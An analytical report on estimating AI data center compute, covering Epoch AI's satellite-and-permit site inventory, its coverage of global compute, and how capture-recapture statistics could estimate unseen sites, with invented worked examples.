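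Epoch AI's inventory covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. It treats buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one site if they share an owner or operator. Together the sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, meaning the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, and 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.48 million H100e.

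### How Epoch AI finds a site

The search for a data center usually starts with a written source. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and older databases among its leads. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings they found to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

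A data center can look like a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit, and the permit application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity is often a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they need to run at full load.

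Finding data centers is easier in the United States, where many local governments put permits online, than in China and the United Arab Emirates, where substations are often inside buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two sites, concludes that satellite images work well for following construction at a known location but poorly for finding new sites. The inventory could therefore miss a large data center that nobody has written about, even though its chillers are visible in satellite images.

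### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so cooling capacity is a good clue to power. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI fitted a model that predicts how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

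total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power use to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information.

Getting from power to compute takes two more steps:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

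H100e = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server, and the IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside those servers. The last number is an H100's peak speed in an 8-bit format, about double its speed in the more precise 16-bit format. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes the types the owner was buying about three months earlier.

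OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has enough disclosures to check these last two steps. Crusoe, which built the site, has reported 103 megawatts of IT power and 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for each of the eight buildings. If only the power were public, an analyst who assumed 2,090 watts per Blackwell chip, including all overheads, would estimate about 49,300 chips per building, or 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000 per building and 1.02 million for the whole site. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the buildings held H100s would have estimated only 71,000 each. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less compute (818,000 H100e) because it uses Amazon's own Trainium chips.

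It is harder to tell when a building starts running. In satellite images from 24 March 2026, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete but had fewer cars outside than the first two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted all four as operational. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, announced that 200 megawatts were running, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the start of the second pair to late May, so its April figure of half a million H100e was about twice what was running.

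The seventh and eighth buildings, which hold a quarter of Abilene's listed compute, have no confirmed opening date. Epoch AI lists them as operational from 1 November because Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked in September, and it assumed Building 3 had opened seven months later. Epoch AI's revised opening date for Building 3 makes that gap eight months, which would move the last opening to late November.

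### How accurate the power estimates are

The cooling model's estimate for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, closely matched a figure derived from a permit. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by standard industry factors.

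Epoch AI could make such direct checks in only two cases, where it had obtained the true cooling capacity. Elsewhere it compared the model's predictions with less direct reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of those values. Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, which makes this a weaker test, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. Its further analysis suggests that 80 percent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If so, when the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true value is between 71 and 140 megawatts in four cases out of five.

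The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

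Several sources together give a better estimate than one. For each Abilene building, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, drawn from reported figures and from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Few sites have that much evidence, and those that do tend to belong to companies that publicize them.

### What the coverage figure means

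To judge how much it has missed, Epoch AI compares the compute it has found at sites with its estimate of all the AI compute sold:

coverage = H100e found at sites ÷ H100e sold

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* compares 5.2 million H100 equivalents operational on 31 March 2026 with the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, a share of 26 percent. The earlier cutoff for sales allows a quarter for installation. Epoch AI reported a share of 44 percent in mid-September, when it had 86 sites, and 46 percent on 3 December, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

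The central estimate of the unseen share is therefore 54 percent, with a range of 21 to 70 percent. This means that for every 100 H100e Epoch AI has found, there are another 117 elsewhere, with a range of 27 to 233. Errors in measuring individual sites probably explain little of this uncertainty. If those errors were independent and the 99 sites were equally large, an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 at each site would leave a standard error of only about 3 percent in the total. Errors that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong overhead or a wrong guess about a company's chips, do not cancel in this way, and neither does an error in the sales total.

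Coverage rises slowly because the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing. If that stock was still growing 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI had to increase the compute in its inventory by about 28 percent between mid-September and early December to raise coverage by two percentage points.

The inventory can't provide an independent estimate of the world total. Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the compute it found by the total estimated from sales, so scaling the found compute back up by that figure just returns the sales estimate. Estimating the missing sites without sales data would require a second list of sites to compare with the first.

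At least one news report has mistaken the share of compute in the inventory for the share missing from it. In November 2025 the inventory covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI estimated was roughly 15 percent of the 15 million delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly quoted the figure as the share on Epoch AI's map. TechSpot, drawing on that article, described obscure facilities that no news coverage or database mentions and said "this hidden subset" accounted for roughly 15 percent of the compute, when the share outside the inventory was about 85 percent.

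Not all of that 85 percent was hidden in any strong sense, since Epoch AI had only just begun and had looked only at large American sites. Even now, it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, which presumably still run many of the chips sold in earlier years. Koopmanschap and Barten make a smaller mistake by applying the 15 percent to the later total of 20.2 million H100e, which would put about 3 million at known sites. Epoch AI's matching figure for that total is 5.2 million.

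### Who is missing

Some companies seem more likely than others to appear in the inventory, so an average coverage rate is not enough to scale up each company's total. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, mostly from company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and papers about AI models. They included systems that were on a single campus and, when they opened, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. They then compared their data with public estimates of chip production and company holdings, and concluded that they had found 10 to 20 percent of the world's qualifying capacity.

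The rate varied widely between companies. The last column below shows each company's chips in the dataset divided by 15 percent, the average rate across the companies.

| Company | Nvidia chips in the dataset | Publicly reported holdings | Coverage | Scaled up at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 149,000 | 350,000 | 43% | 993,000 |
| Microsoft | 118,000 | 475,000–855,000 | 14–25% | 787,000 |
| Google | 8,000 | 170,000 | 5% | 53,000 |
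| ByteDance | 8,000 | 310,000 | 3% | 53,000 |
| Amazon Web Services | none | 200,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Apple | none | 180,000 | 0% | 0 |

The result is reasonable for Microsoft, but it is nearly three times the reported number for Meta and less than a third of it for Google. For Apple it is zero, and would be with any multiplier. In general, if a company's own coverage is c₁ and the average is c, dividing by the average gives c₁ ÷ c times the right answer. The reported holdings are uncertain, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some conflict, but no plausible correction would give Meta and Google the same coverage.

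Pilz and colleagues put coverage of Amazon at 10 percent in their summary and zero in their detailed comparison. The difference probably comes from clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 without making clear whether they were on one campus. Including 20,000 of those chips would bring coverage to exactly 10 percent of the 200,000.

The dataset's coverage also varies by type of chip. It contains 20 to 37 percent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had made by late 2024, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Nvidia and AMD, which sell to many customers, gain from publicizing successful projects, whereas Google had little reason to advertise chips it used only in its own data centers. Their automated search also looked for the H100 by name, which may have slightly raised the H100's share.

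Coverage of China depends on how it is measured. It was under 1.5 percent for the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China, and zero for the H20. It was 3 percent or less for ByteDance and Tencent, the two big Chinese companies in the comparison. Yet measured by total performance, the dataset contained 10 to 20 percent of China's capacity every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as the worldwide rate. Chinese announcements often give a system's performance without naming its chips, so these systems count toward coverage of the country but not of any chip type. Pilz and colleagues conclude that growing secrecy in China has had little effect on their coverage. That may be right, but they took their figure for China's total capacity from the market research firm IDC, and a system that IDC also missed would not lower the measured rate.

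Larger systems are also more likely to appear in the data. Pilz and colleagues found a plausible match for about half of the 25 largest training runs, far above their overall coverage. This match rate is partly circular, because they knew of the supercomputers behind three of the runs only from reports about the runs themselves. They expect big cloud companies to announce their largest systems for publicity and say nothing about the smaller ones.

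Epoch AI now maintains a database of GPU clusters with the same scope. Its newer inventory improves on that database by checking sites against images and permits instead of relying mainly on disclosures, which should help most with companies that build large sites and say little about them. But the newer inventory has biases too, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and accepts smaller ones abroad than in the United States to improve geographic balance. Most of the entries are still American. Epoch AI also used the older database to find leads, so the two lists are not independent.

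### Announcements and construction

Satellite images can also show whether the written sources are right. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists confirmed this from an image taken the day before. In April 2025 Khazna announced the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundation were still missing. The steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August, unless Khazna meant something else by the term. The company had promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

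An inventory based on Khazna's press releases would have counted compute that did not exist yet, but one based on the permits for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis would have understated the power on site. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. These are only two cases, chosen partly because good images were available, so they don't show which kind of error is more common.

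The same study tested how much an analyst can infer about power. Two substations at Colossus looked about the same size, and the local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one. The analyst inferred 150 megawatts for the other, which matched a later statement from the utility. Even for Colossus, one of the most photographed data centers in the world, Epoch AI's cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite annotations, so the study is not a fully independent test of the method.

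### Small sites

The Federation of American Scientists limits its claims to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. A facility that size needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which stand out on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. A facility a tenth that size can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

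The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore doesn't show whether the software can recognize data centers between about 3 and 10 megawatts. Searching a country for data centers is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. If the software mistook one in a thousand ordinary buildings for a data center, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

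Electricity records have a similar problem. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have loads like that too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States.

A limit measured in megawatts also misses more compute as chips improve. Ten megawatts can power about 6,900 H100e with H100s but about 12,000 with Blackwells. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million H100e might remain unaccounted for. One owner would need more than 80 buildings full of Blackwells to hide that much in facilities below the limit. That would be hard to keep secret, but many unrelated owners could easily have a million H100e between them without trying to hide anything. Epoch AI itself expects that sites under 100 megawatts could hold a significant amount of compute. Deliberate concealment makes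 detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

### Known sites with unknown users

Finding a data center does not reveal who uses its chips. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with an estimated 584,000 H100e, more than half as much as Abilene. It lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no user. The owner is clear in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, but the entry marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative. Both sites count fully toward the 46 percent, so outsiders can use this inventory to trace less than 46 percent of the world's compute to a particular developer.

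The gap is widest for developers that rent. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026, and each of them also serves other customers. At Abilene, Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, and outsiders know this only because the companies announced it. Many such contracts are secret, and they can change during construction. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts of total power but decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to take a 900-megawatt site next door. Someone looking at a satellite image could easily mistake Microsoft's buildings for more of OpenAI's.

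## Estimating the unseen from two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how much is missing from both. An analyst must be able to match entries between the lists, but doesn't need an outside total, such as the estimate of chip sales that Epoch AI's coverage figure depends on.

The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used the idea in 1896 to estimate numbers of plaice. A biologist marks and releases one catch of fish, then counts the marked fish in a second catch. If very few are marked, the population must be much larger than the first catch. Researchers in other fields have since used the method. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions estimates of the number of faults in large computer programs, and *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van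 Baelen and colleagues, 2020) uses the method to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels.

Data centers look like good candidates for capture-recapture because they stay in one place and show up in two quite different kinds of evidence, paperwork and satellite images. A count of sites would also include buildings full of smuggled chips, which sales data can't trace to an owner. Even so, no published estimate of AI compute seems to use the method. The closest work may be *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies it to gaps in the activity logs of AI agents and uses only synthetic data.

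### The basic estimate

Suppose that a country's permit records reveal 60 AI data centers, that a search of satellite images finds 40, and that 24 sites are on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) The permit list includes 24 of the 40 sites on the satellite list, or 60 percent. If it also includes 60 percent of all the sites in the country, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists, n₁₁ for the number of sites on both and N for the unknown total, this is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

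n₁ ÷ N ≈ n₁₁ ÷ n₂, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₁ = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

| | On the satellite list | Not on the satellite list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the permit list | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not on the permit list | 16 | 24 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The two lists together show 76 sites, which leaves 24 unseen.

The formula tends to give totals that are too high when the lists are short, and it fails completely if they don't overlap, because it then divides by zero. Douglas Chapman's correction from 1951 fixes the second problem and reduces the first:

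N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (n₁₁ + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 ÷ 25 − 1 ≈ 99

The standard error of Chapman's estimate is about 9.4 here, so the usual 95 percent interval runs from 81 to 117. A symmetrical interval doesn't suit this problem very well, since the total can't be lower than the 76 sites already seen but could be much higher than 100. Mauricio Sadinle proposed an alternative in 2009 that adds half a site to each count and puts the error on a logarithmic scale:

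75.5 + 24.6 × e^(±0.81)

Here 24.6 is the adjusted estimate of the number of unseen sites, and 0.81 is 1.96 standard errors of its logarithm. The interval for the total runs from 86 to 131 sites, or 10 to 55 unseen sites. It accounts only for chance in which sites appear on each list. If the method's assumptions are wrong, the true total could easily be outside the interval.

### Lists that exist

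Epoch AI's inventory of 99 sites is the obvious first list, and several others could serve as the second. Data Center Map, an industry database, listed more than 3,000 operating and 1,500 planned American data centers in February 2026 (Seets and Radde, 2026, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*). The energy data company Cleanview lists more than 500 planned American sites and describes its sources in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Business Insider mapped 1,240 American sites for a project described in the Online Journalism Awards' *the true cost of data centers*. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) offers a downloadable data center atlas.

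For the rest of the world, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries. Its data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the largest AI sites opened.

Whether any two of these lists would give a usable estimate depends on the method's assumptions. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which uses capture-recapture to study deaths in Gaza, gives four: the population stays the same while both lists are made, every member is equally likely to be on a given list, the lists are independent, and entries are matched between lists without error. A fifth is worth adding for data centers, that every entry is a real site of the right kind.

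### A population that keeps growing

AI compute is far from a fixed population, since the stock doubles in under nine months even at its slower recent rate.

Growth in the number of sites does not by itself make the estimate wrong. Suppose a permit list made in January includes 60 of the 100 running sites, and by December there are 200 sites. If a satellite list made in December includes 40 percent of both the old and the new sites, it will have 80 entries, including 24 that are on the permit list. The formula gives 60 × 80 ÷ 24 = 200, the correct total for December.

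But the satellite search may be better at finding new sites, because cleared land and cranes attract attention. If it finds 20 percent of the old sites and 60 percent of the new ones, the satellite list will still have 80 entries, but only 12 will be on the permit list. The estimate will then be 400, twice the true number. Epoch AI's inventory has this kind of bias because it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. An analyst could reduce the problem by limiting both lists to sites that opened in the same period.

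A site's opening date matters more than the date it joined the list. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's inventory had just over 60 sites in July 2026. The inventory had 99 by the end of November. Its estimated coverage rose from 27 to 46 percent in about the same period, so many of the additions were probably existing sites that Epoch AI had only just found.

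### Matching and false entries

Names are a poor way to match data centers. Cleanview found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas filed under the name Longhorn Data Center, and reports that Meta has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Such names may become more common. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a shift toward leases, joint ventures and special-purpose companies, which separate the users of compute from the owners of the buildings and equipment.

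Matching entries by coordinates works better, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as one site. Epoch AI combines nearby buildings, and Richardson and colleagues use one entry per project, even when a project includes several facilities. A permit may cover only one phase of a campus, so one entry in Epoch AI's inventory could correspond to three permits under three company names.

Missed matches make the estimated total too high. If an analyst overlooks 6 of the 24 matches in the invented example, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. The two lists also appear to contain 82 different sites, when they contain 76.

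In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) compared his own census of 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in Bali, built from Google listings, with an independent list from Foursquare. His first two-list estimate was unusable because of duplicates, outdated entries and missed matches. He then checked 120 of the unmatched Foursquare entries by hand and found that 33 percent were in his census. Assuming the same rate for all the unmatched entries nearly doubled the overlap and nearly halved the estimate, to about 9,400.

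Even the corrected estimate was about twice his census count. Much of the difference came from entries such as food stalls, hotel bars and a cooking school. The method had estimated the number of all things that might appear on either list, but he wanted to study only restaurants, cafés and bars.

General lists of data centers would cause the same trouble, because most of their entries probably have few AI chips or none. Wiseman (2026) notes that a "data center" can be anything from several servers in a closet-sized space to a hyperscale facility, and reports that Data Center Map listed 4,767 in the United States in September. If that list included every American site in Epoch AI's inventory, the formula would return 4,767, the length of the longer list. An analyst would have to remove the ordinary data centers first, and that requires knowing which buildings contain AI chips.

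Planned sites are another source of false entries, because developers may never build some of them. Pennsylvania, for example, has 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data centers and 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Gibbs (2026), *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*. If 15 of the 60 permits in the invented example were for sites that nobody built, the right calculation would be 45 × 40 ÷ 24 = 75, and the original estimate of 100 would be a third too high. In general, if a fraction f of one list is false and none of the false entries match the other list, the estimate is 1 ÷ (1 − f) times the right answer.

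### Sites that are easier to find

An analyst can reduce matching errors and false entries with enough work, but unequal chances of detection are harder to fix because they also affect the sites nobody has found. Big data centers are easier to see from above and more likely to need permits. Suppose the same 60 permits and 40 satellite finds came from a country with 60 large sites and 80 small ones:

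| | Large sites | Small sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the permit list | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| On the satellite list | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| On both lists | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| On at least one list | 52 | 24 | 76 |
| True number | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Share on at least one list | 87% | 30% | 54% |

The last column has the same counts as before, so an analyst who ignores size will again estimate 100 sites instead of the true 140. Of the 64 unseen sites, 56 are small. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals of 44 × 30 ÷ 22 = 60 large sites and 16 × 10 ÷ 2 = 80 small sites.

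Separating sites by size may not be enough, because the chance of detection also depends on local rules. Floodlight, a climate news organization, found in *This permit, common for dry cleaners* that Texas had let some data centers, including Stargate, first obtain minor air permits for their power plants, with little or no public notice. A list based only on major permits would include these sites late or not at all, even though they are among the largest in the country.

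The estimate excludes any site that has no chance of appearing on either list. A shipping container of AI chips in an ordinary warehouse, with no generator permit, might be such a site. Comparing permits with satellite images would give no information about how many such sites exist.

### When the lists are not independent

The basic formula assumes that being on the satellite list does not change a site's chance of being on the permit list. The usual measure of any departure from this is an odds ratio, θ. Let n₁₀ be the number of sites only on the permit list, n₀₁ the number only on the satellite list and n₀₀ the number on neither. Among sites on the satellite list, the odds of having a permit entry are n₁₁ to n₀₁, or 24 to 16. Among all other sites, the odds are n₁₀ to n₀₀, or 36 to an unknown number. Dividing the first odds by the second gives

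θ = (n₁₁ × n₀₀) ÷ (n₁₀ × n₀₁)

and rearranging gives the unseen count:

n₀₀ = θ × n₁₀ × n₀₁ ÷ n₁₁ = θ × 36 × 16 ÷ 24 = 24θ

If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and there are 24 unseen sites. With positive dependence, where sites on one list are more likely to be on the other, θ is above 1. An odds ratio of 3 means 72 unseen sites and a total of 148. With negative dependence, θ is below 1, and an odds ratio of 0.5 means 12 unseen sites and a total of 88.

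We can't tell from the two lists which of these is right. The lists give three counts, 24, 36 and 16, and the basic model uses all of them to estimate three unknowns (the total and each list's chance of including a site). Any positive value of θ would therefore fit the data perfectly. This makes independence an identifying assumption, which means that the data can't test it but we can't get a single estimate without it.

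Two lists can be positively dependent even if the people who make them have no contact. In the example with large and small sites, the lists are independent within each group, but θ is about 2.7 for all sites together because large sites are more likely to be on both. Sun and colleagues give a medical example in which death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cases of cancer. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) adds that positive dependence is common in two-list studies of disease and population.

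For data centers, the compilers also use many of the same leads. Epoch AI starts many of its searches from news reports. Cleanview reads local news too, and when it finds one project it looks for others in the same city or on the developer's website, where a single permit "might lead to another 20". Business Insider's database draws on property records, local reporting and satellite images, and Epoch AI's inventory also uses satellite images. A site that no journalist has written about is more likely to be missing from all three.

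Negative dependence is also possible. Sun and colleagues mention clinics that serve separate areas, so that a patient on one clinic's list is unlikely to be on another's. Something similar would happen if researchers used satellite images mainly in countries that don't publish permits. Epoch AI's lower size limit for sites abroad could produce mild negative dependence when the other list comes mostly from American records. An owner who wants to hide a site, however, would try to keep it off both lists, which would raise θ.

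An analyst who doesn't know θ may still be able to put limits on it, an approach Sun and colleagues develop. If θ is between 1 and 3, the invented example has between 100 and 148 sites, and allowing for chance widens the range to roughly 86 to 230. If the analyst is confident only that the dependence isn't negative, 100 is a minimum before allowing for chance. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) uses a similar sensitivity analysis, repeating an estimate for a range of odds ratios.

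θ is probably above 1 for most pairs of data center lists, because the lists share news sources and large sites are more visible. A two-list estimate would then be too low. But missed matches and false entries raise the estimate, so an analyst could treat it as a minimum only after cleaning the lists thoroughly.

### From sites to compute

Even a good estimate of the number of sites would not give the amount of compute. Epoch AI's entries range from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000, and each counts as one site. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 18 percent of the 775 projects by number but 48 percent by investment value. Investment value stands in for compute here because most projects don't publish chip counts.

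To estimate total compute, an analyst divides the compute at listed sites by the chance that a site of that size was found. Suppose large sites in the example average 200,000 H100e and small ones 10,000. The 52 large sites on the lists then have 10.4 million H100e. The lists include 86.7 percent of large sites, so dividing by 0.867 gives 12 million for all large sites. The 24 small sites on the lists have 240,000 H100e. The lists include 30 percent of small sites, so dividing by 0.3 gives 800,000. The estimated total is 12.8 million H100e, and 2.16 million of that is not on the lists. The lists therefore miss 46 percent of the sites but only 17 percent of the compute.

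An analyst who ignored size would estimate that only 24 sites are missing. At 140,000 H100e each, the average for the listed sites, they would have about 3.4 million H100e in total. The analyst would therefore underestimate the number of missing sites and overestimate their compute.

Real sites don't come in two sizes, and the owner and country matter too. In 1989 and 1990, Richard Huggins and Juha Alho developed versions of capture-recapture in which each member of the population has its own chance of being on a list, depending on characteristics such as size. An analyst can estimate how these characteristics affect detection from the listed sites alone, by looking at which sites on one list are also on the other. If pᵢ is site i's estimated chance of being on the permit list and qᵢ its chance of being on the satellite list, its chance of being on at least one is

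πᵢ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ) × (1 − qᵢ)

and total compute is the sum of cᵢ ÷ πᵢ over all the sites on either list, where cᵢ is the compute at site i. This is inverse-probability weighting. A site with a 25 percent chance of being found counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar sites that nobody found. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops a more flexible version that also assumes the lists are independent only among members with the same characteristics.

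The weights can be very unstable for groups with little overlap. *drpop* (2021), a guide to software for these estimates, also notes this limitation. In the example, only two small sites are on both lists. One fewer match would double the estimated number of small sites to 160, and one more would reduce it to 53. The effect on total compute is much smaller, because small sites would still have only about 0.5 to 1.6 million of the roughly 13 million H100e.

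The greater risk for a compute estimate is missing a very large site. The weights assume that the eight unseen large sites resemble the 52 on the lists and average 200,000 H100e. If one of them were as big as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 1.48 million H100e, the total would rise by nearly 1.3 million. Both lists may be unlikely to miss a site as famous as Colossus 2, but a regulator would care most about a large site whose owner had avoided publicity.

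The method also requires the same information about every listed site, which is often missing. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of their projects, which represented 36 percent of the investment. A site known only from a permit might have a figure for backup generators but none for chips, while one known only from satellite images might have a cooling estimate but no identified owner.

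### Developers whose names are public

Using capture-recapture to count the leading AI developers doesn't show how much compute they use. If two lists each name OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the formula gives 5 × 5 ÷ 5 = 5 developers, with none unseen, which may well be correct. Applying the method to chips instead would require matching individual chips across two lists, but no public list itemizes the chips that Google assigns to DeepMind.

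An analyst could estimate how many data centers one developer uses, but the lists would be short. If one list had eight of OpenAI's sites, another had six, and four were on both, the estimate would be 12, with an interval of 10 to 32 by Sadinle's method. One missing site the size of Abilene would have over a million H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The sites would also not be independent, since a company that decides to keep its data centers secret can keep many of them off both lists. And outsiders often don't know which rented sites to include.

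The method is better suited to the many smaller cloud companies and private owners in Epoch AI's "other" category, because they probably have many sites of moderate size. A two-list estimate of their compute would help check the 3.36 million H100e that Epoch AI assigns to the category, but someone would first have to work out which of their buildings contain AI chips.

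## Using three or more lists

Two lists can't show whether being on one changes a site's chance of being on the other. A third list gives some evidence, because an analyst can count how many of its sites are missing from both of the first two.

The invented country from before has 60 large sites and 80 small ones. Permits reveal 60 sites, satellite images reveal 40, and 24 are on both lists. The third list contains the 38 sites that companies have named in public statements, which include half of the large sites but only a tenth of the small ones.

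| | Named by a company | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Permit and satellite | 11 | 13 |
| Permit only | 12 | 24 |
| Satellite only | 5 | 11 |
| Neither | 10 | unknown |

Ten of the named sites are on neither of the other lists. Among named sites, the odds ratio between permits and satellite images is therefore (11 × 10) ÷ (12 × 5) = 1.83, where independent lists would give 1. If the odds ratio is the same among sites that no company has named, then

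(13 × unseen) ÷ (24 × 11) = 1.83, so unseen ≈ 37

The three lists together show 86 sites, so the estimated total is 123. The two-list estimate was 100 and the true number is 140, so the third list removes a little over half of the error.

### The log-linear model

With k lists, there are 2^k patterns of being on or off each list. An analyst can count the sites in every pattern except absence from all the lists, so three lists give seven counts and five lists give 31.

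The usual way to estimate the missing count is the log-linear model, which Stephen Fienberg applied to this problem in 1972. For three lists it is

log m = u + u₁a + u₂b + u₃c + u₁₂ab + u₁₃ac + u₂₃bc + u₁₂₃abc

where m is the expected number of sites with a given pattern, and a, b and c are 1 if the site is on the permit, satellite and company lists and 0 if it isn't. For a site on no list, every term but the first disappears, so the expected number of unseen sites is e^u. The terms with two subscripts describe dependence between pairs of lists. For example, e^u₁₂ is the odds ratio between permits and satellite images among sites that no company has named. The last term, u₁₂₃, allows that odds ratio to be different among named sites.

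The model has eight unknowns and the data provide seven counts. Analysts usually get around this by setting u₁₂₃ to zero, which is the assumption of no highest-order interaction. The unseen count is then

n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ ÷ (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁) = 11 × 24 × 11 × 10 ÷ (13 × 12 × 5) ≈ 37

where the subscripts show the pattern, so n₁₁₀ is the number of sites on the first two lists but not the third. For any number of lists, the formula multiplies the counts for sites on an odd number of lists and divides by the counts for sites on an even number.

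The best argument for this assumption is that it allows any amount of dependence between the lists in each pair. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, cite a 1995 article's argument that it is more likely to be roughly right than an assumption that particular pairs of lists are independent.

It is still wrong in the invented example, where the true odds ratio is 1.83 among named sites and 2.66 among the others. Much of the dependence again comes from size. Most named sites are large, so they vary less in size than the unnamed ones, and their odds ratio is lower.

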